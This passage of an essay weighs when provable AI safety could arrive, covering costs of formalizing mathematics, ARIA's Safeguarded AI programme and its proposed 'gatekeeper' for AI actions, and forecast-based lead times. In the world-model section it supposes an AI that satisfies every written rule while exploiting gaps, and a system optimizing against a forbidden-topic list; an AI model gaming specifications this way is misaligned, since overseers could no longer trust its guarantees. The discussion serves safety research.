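In January 2026, Urban thought it "quite possible" that most reasonably written mathematics textbooks and papers would be autoformalized within the year, but added "Or perhaps not". By mid-November that looked very unlikely for textbooks, if the corpus is anywhere near 1,000 books. Forecasts have also been too pessimistic. Buzzard's grant allowed five years for the foundations of a proof that agents then completed in 11 days, about 170 times faster.

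## What would the estimate mean for when provable safety could arrive?

If a funded team started in January 2027, it could finish the middle-case library between January 2028 and January 2029. Provable safety could arrive earlier or much later. Some useful proofs need almost none of the library, and the most ambitious ones need world models and specifications that nobody yet knows how to write. The library matters most for systems in between, such as insulin pumps, whose equations engineers already trust.

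### What advocates have said about dates

Advocates have rarely named a year. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that it would "soon be technically feasible" to build AI systems that provably satisfy human requirements. They based this partly on progress in automated proving, where an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath's library in 2020 and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. The only future dates they gave were for the arrival of the danger, citing Metaculus forecasts that put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most tasks, at 2027 or 2032 depending on the definition.

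In August 2024 Omohundro replied to Andrew Dickson, who doubts that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Judging by the 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the forecast about proving has held up well. Safety applications have come more slowly, and in mid-2026 ARIA was still inviting teams to find out which security-critical systems could be verified.

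Dalrymple and colleagues came closest to forecasting the library itself. They outlined a system that would read all of the mathematical and computer science literature, translate each statement into formal language and try to prove it. A translation would count as correct if the system could prove it and if it helped prove other statements, as the original did. The translator would then train on the successes. They thought a full solution might be possible "in the coming years". Agents now formalize whole textbooks, but the proposed test of correctness looks too weak. When Meek and colleagues compared formalized numerical analysis statements with the book, many of those that failed had been proved and were usable but covered only part of what the book claimed.

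ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* is the vaguest about timing. ARIA believes it will "eventually" be possible to build models that people can audit and that capture the physical and social conditions of human flourishing, and concludes that researchers should start building them now.

### ARIA's schedule and its changes

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and a fixed end date. In the original plan, some teams would build mathematical tools, a single non-profit organization would receive an £18 million grant to develop the machine learning, and other teams would apply the tools to physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA hoped the results would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what other AI systems propose to do.

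| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | ARIA publishes the original plan |
| Mid-2024 | The programme begins |
| November 2025 | ARIA cancels the £18 million machine-learning grant and later moves the money to tools |
| By May 2026 | ARIA drops its second call for physical applications and turns to cybersecurity; Ammann replaces Dalrymple as director |
| May 2026 | ARIA publishes a revised plan |
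| 1 July 2026 | A call for verified security-critical systems closes |
| End of 2027 | The programme is due to end |

Dalrymple explained the first cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He came to think ARIA would probably fund none of the applicants, because ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the grant was meant to buy. ARIA said it dropped the physical applications because the programme had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, an assumption it considers false. By May 2026 ARIA also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

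ARIA's £18 million would have been enough for the applied library, which is estimated to cost at most $10 million in the middle case. ARIA is spending the money on general tools for modelling and proof, which only partly overlap with the library. It has also postponed the uses that would most need stochastic calculus and control theory. Medical devices and energy dispatch are still among its later goals, but it hasn't decided whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. Ammann expects the most important uses to come after the programme ends, and doesn't try to predict how far verification will have spread by then.

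### Does the library have to come first?

Some proofs do have to wait for the mathematics to be formalized. A Lean proof that random meals won't push a patient's glucose out of range needs the stochastic calculus described earlier. Without it, the engineer has to assume the missing theorems.

But many valuable proofs don't use that mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a guarantee that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which they consider easy to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest AI chips that work only in a permitted place or that their owners can switch off remotely. They think such partial successes may be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals fail. Omohundro has said that nothing he and Tegmark propose needs mathematics beyond a graduate student's reach.

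How soon provable safety could arrive depends heavily on which guarantee is chosen, as the example of DNA synthesis machines shows. Dickson argues that proving a given sequence harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body, perhaps over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion more complicated ones. Omohundro replies that the machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved authority. Proving that it does so involves cryptography and secure hardware but no biology. The authority would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous, which is the hard question. Dickson is right about the guarantee he describes, but Omohundro's weaker one is still worth having.

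Some physical systems can also be verified without waiting for a library. In 2015, two years before Mathlib existed, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and his co-authors published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Their proofs covered part of the problem and assumed that aircraft respond correctly and nothing breaks. They used simulations to study problems that the proofs revealed. With a library, such a proof would have taken less work and could have used weaker assumptions.

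### Could AI systems formalize the mathematics when a proof needs it?

A company could also skip the library and have agents formalize only what its product uses. The insulin pump needs at most five of the twelve fields. Suppose it needs 80 pages from each, for a total of 400 pages, or one textbook equivalent. At $200 a page, the agents would cost $80,000. At the speed of the combinatorics project, they would finish in under a week. One expert could check the statements in about 180 hours at 40 minutes each, or about 700 hours at the slower rate from the logic textbook. The whole job would take between one and five months, which seems acceptable for a medical device that also needs clinical trials.

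In the sphere-packing project, agents similarly formalized the background they lacked on the way to two particular theorems. If every safety proof could be formalized this way, it would hardly matter when the library was completed.

The next product might come from a company that chose different definitions, and somebody would have to check those from scratch. Thirty products at 180 hours each would take 5,400 hours to check, as long as it would take to check every statement in the middle-case library once. A regulator would also have to understand a new set of definitions for each manufacturer. ARIA wants regulators to be able to accept a vendor's proof, and teams to be able to build on each other's verified components. Both are much easier if everyone uses the same definitions.

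Formalizing on demand therefore seems a good way to decide what to add to the library first, as long as one group controls the basic definitions. But it is a poor substitute for the library in an emergency, when many companies would need the same few experts at once.

### Are world models and specifications harder?

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and the world is more than symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the lander that carried NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. They showed that certain faults in the code could not make it fail, but proved nothing about the landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of that risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce a 50% chance of failure to 40%.

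Omohundro answers that engineers already have good models and know where they apply. They build bridges that last for generations, and a formal proof could show anyone that a design follows their rules. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges, reporting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. But another participant in the exchange pointed out that design rules assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand. An AI system that wanted it to fall could satisfy every written rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro accepts that an adversary might, for example, tamper with how steel beams are made, and says the formal models must cover such weaknesses too. That makes the world model much larger, and formalizing structural engineering textbooks wouldn't supply the missing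 parts.

Measurements may be as hard to get as equations. Dickson mentions a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Few safety proofs need a brain in such detail, and the nondeterministic models described earlier avoid the need for it by allowing for every behaviour on a list. But a cautious list may include behaviours that no useful system can handle. If the model of the pump lets patients eat any amount at any speed, no controller can keep their glucose below 180.

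Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so it must be possible to predict the world well enough to plan in it. This shows at most that accurate prediction is possible, not that anyone can write the prediction down in a form that people can read and a verifier can use. They grant that, for human behaviour, predicting accurately may conflict with writing the prediction in such a form.

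Specifications have a similar problem. For the pump, the specification is a range of glucose levels. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, somebody has to define harm, and whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next. A measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a capable system optimizes against it. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of specifications, with help from AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that help to improve as AI does, because AI systems can find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. The audit of CLEVER's 161 programming problems shows that this works for small programs, but for a concept like harm, the disagreements are often about ethics.

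Proofs about large neural networks may never be necessary. Omohundro doubts that trying to bound the behaviour of something as complex as a language model is fruitful. He would have the network write a simple program or control rule with a proof that it is safe, and would run only programs that have such a proof. This would suit a pump or a firewall, but it doesn't obviously suit a chatbot or a household robot, where the useful behaviour comes from the network itself and nobody has a simple program that does the same.

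The next table gives a judgement of what would probably delay each kind of guarantee most.

| System | Applied mathematics needed | Probable bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Login software | Almost none | Verifying existing code and hardware |
| Insulin pump | At most five fields | Stochastic theorems and patient data |
| National power grid | Most of the twelve fields | The world model |
| General-purpose chatbot | Unclear | The specification |

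So the library is a bottleneck for a middle group of systems. Dickson's strongest examples, such as misinformation and loss of control over AI, fall outside that group, and finishing the library would do little to speed up guarantees against them.

### What has to be paid for again with each system

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI could spread its costs over time. A company has to repeat safety tests for each new model, but specifications, verification methods and, most clearly, the library of formalized mathematics can serve many systems once somebody has developed them.

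The modelling, measuring and proving come back with each new product, and in part with many later changes to it. Suppose the library costs L, a company spends F on the first proof for a product, and each of u later changes costs C. For N products, the total is

L + N·(F + u·C)

Suppose a $5 million library supports 100 products. Each product's first proof costs $200,000, and each of its 40 changes over ten years costs $20,000. These last two prices are invented for illustration. Each product then costs $1 million and all 100 cost $100 million, so the library is about 5% of the total. Halving the price of a change would save $40 million, eight times the cost of the library.

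AI agents could make changes to the code easy, since the safety theorem stays the same, but changes to the world model or the specification need a person. The library also reduces F and C, since engineers can cite a theorem instead of proving it, much as the builders of a second kernel could have reused seL4's tools.

Dickson points out that even with a correct proof, a buyer still has to verify that the physical machine matches it, with the same circuits and no hidden back door. He thinks guarantees about physical machines would need continuous inspection. Someone using a chatbot on somebody else's computer has no way to check. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that runs only programs that have a valid proof, and Omohundro adds sensors that erase the machine's cryptographic keys if anyone opens it. In 2026 ARIA still listed tying a proof to the right system among its open challenges.

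Dalrymple and colleagues suggest guaranteeing a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. A proof that glucose stays in range for a week is easier than one for a lifetime, because errors have less time to build up. But weekly verification would mean about 520 proofs over ten years, so it helps only if machines can do nearly all of them. Recurring work like this could delay ordinary use for years, though it wouldn't delay the first impressive proof.

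### Does faster AI progress buy time?

The AI improvements that speed up formalization also bring dangerous systems closer. Dickson grants that AI is likely to help with proofs, but considers modelling and specification the greater obstacles. Experts have already spent millions of hours on the relevant science, so he doubts that even many human-level AI systems would change much. He thinks only superintelligence might, and by then the danger would have arrived. Omohundro calls this the approach's biggest challenge and describes a race between AI for safety and AI for dangerous capabilities.

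A simple calculation shows when faster progress helps. Suppose dangerous systems are D months away at today's pace, agents need W months to write the library, and people need H months to check it afterwards. If AI progress speeds up k times, both D and W shrink, but H stays the same. The lead time, meaning the gap between the finished library and the dangerous systems, is

(D − W)/k − H

The table uses D = 48, which is arbitrary; W = 10.5, from the middle case; and H = 12, which lies between the estimates for six reviewers.

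| Speed of AI progress | Dangerous systems after | Library written after | Library checked after | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 48 months | 10.5 months | 22.5 months | 25.5 months |
| Twice as fast | 24 months | 5 months | 17 months | 7 months |
| Four times as fast | 12 months | 2.5 months | 14.5 months | 2.5 months too late |

With faster progress, the library is finished eight months sooner, but the danger arrives three years sooner. The result would be less severe if people checked the early books while agents wrote the later ones, or if AI systems did part of the checking. With twelve reviewers instead of six, the library in the last row would be finished about three months before the danger arrives. An earlier start adds the same number of months in every row.

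Slowing AI development would also lengthen the lead, if somebody used the time. Omohundro signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He thinks any pause would add only a little time, but that it would have lasting value if people used it to work out the pieces that provable safety needs. The library is one of those pieces, and a team could finish it in a pause of realistic length because the money and the agents already exist.

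ARIA plans to release its tools openly so that AI companies can train models on them. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win" because models that prove more make the tools more useful. This training could also make models better at reasoning in general. Nobody seems to have measured how large that effect is, but a large one would cancel some of the time gained.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts of when AI systems will do AI research themselves, or match people generally, differ by decades. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). In July 2026, Metaculus forecast a weak form of general AI for August 2028 and a stronger one for October 2032, close to the dates that Tegmark and Omohundro cited three years earlier. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert estimate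 of 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives before 2100. These dates give only a range, because OpenAI's is a target rather than a neutral forecast and the others are for general AI rather than automated research.

| Library, if work starts in January 2027 | Compared with March 2028 | Compared with October 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Ready in January 2028 | 2 months earlier | 57 months earlier |
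| Ready in January 2029 | 10 months later | 45 months earlier |
| Ready in July 2030, with the slowest checking | 28 months later | 27 months earlier |

If the 2050 estimate is right, even formalizing the mathematics by hand would be fast enough. Twenty people writing every line of the middle case would finish in about 17 years, in 2044. They would have little reason to do it that way, because even if AI systems stopped improving now, agents working at a steady rate of one textbook equivalent a month would write the same material in 30 months.

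The time agents need to write the library therefore doesn't determine when provable safety arrives in either kind of forecast, because agents have plenty of time if progress is slow and get faster if it is fast. Shared definitions and trained reviewers are worth funding early in both cases, because they cost little compared with what ARIA has already set aside and may be the last part to be finished if progress is fast. A team short of time should also check the definitions first, since wrong ones can produce false guarantees.

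Narrow guarantees for software and secure hardware make sense as the first goal on either view, because they need little of the library. The forecasts matter more for pumps and grids. Engineers would probably have a few demonstrations by March 2028, and by the 2030s they would have had time to collect the data, prove the theorems and persuade regulators. Adoption could be slower than the mathematics in both cases, and Omohundro suspects that the big changes won't happen until AI systems have caused disasters.
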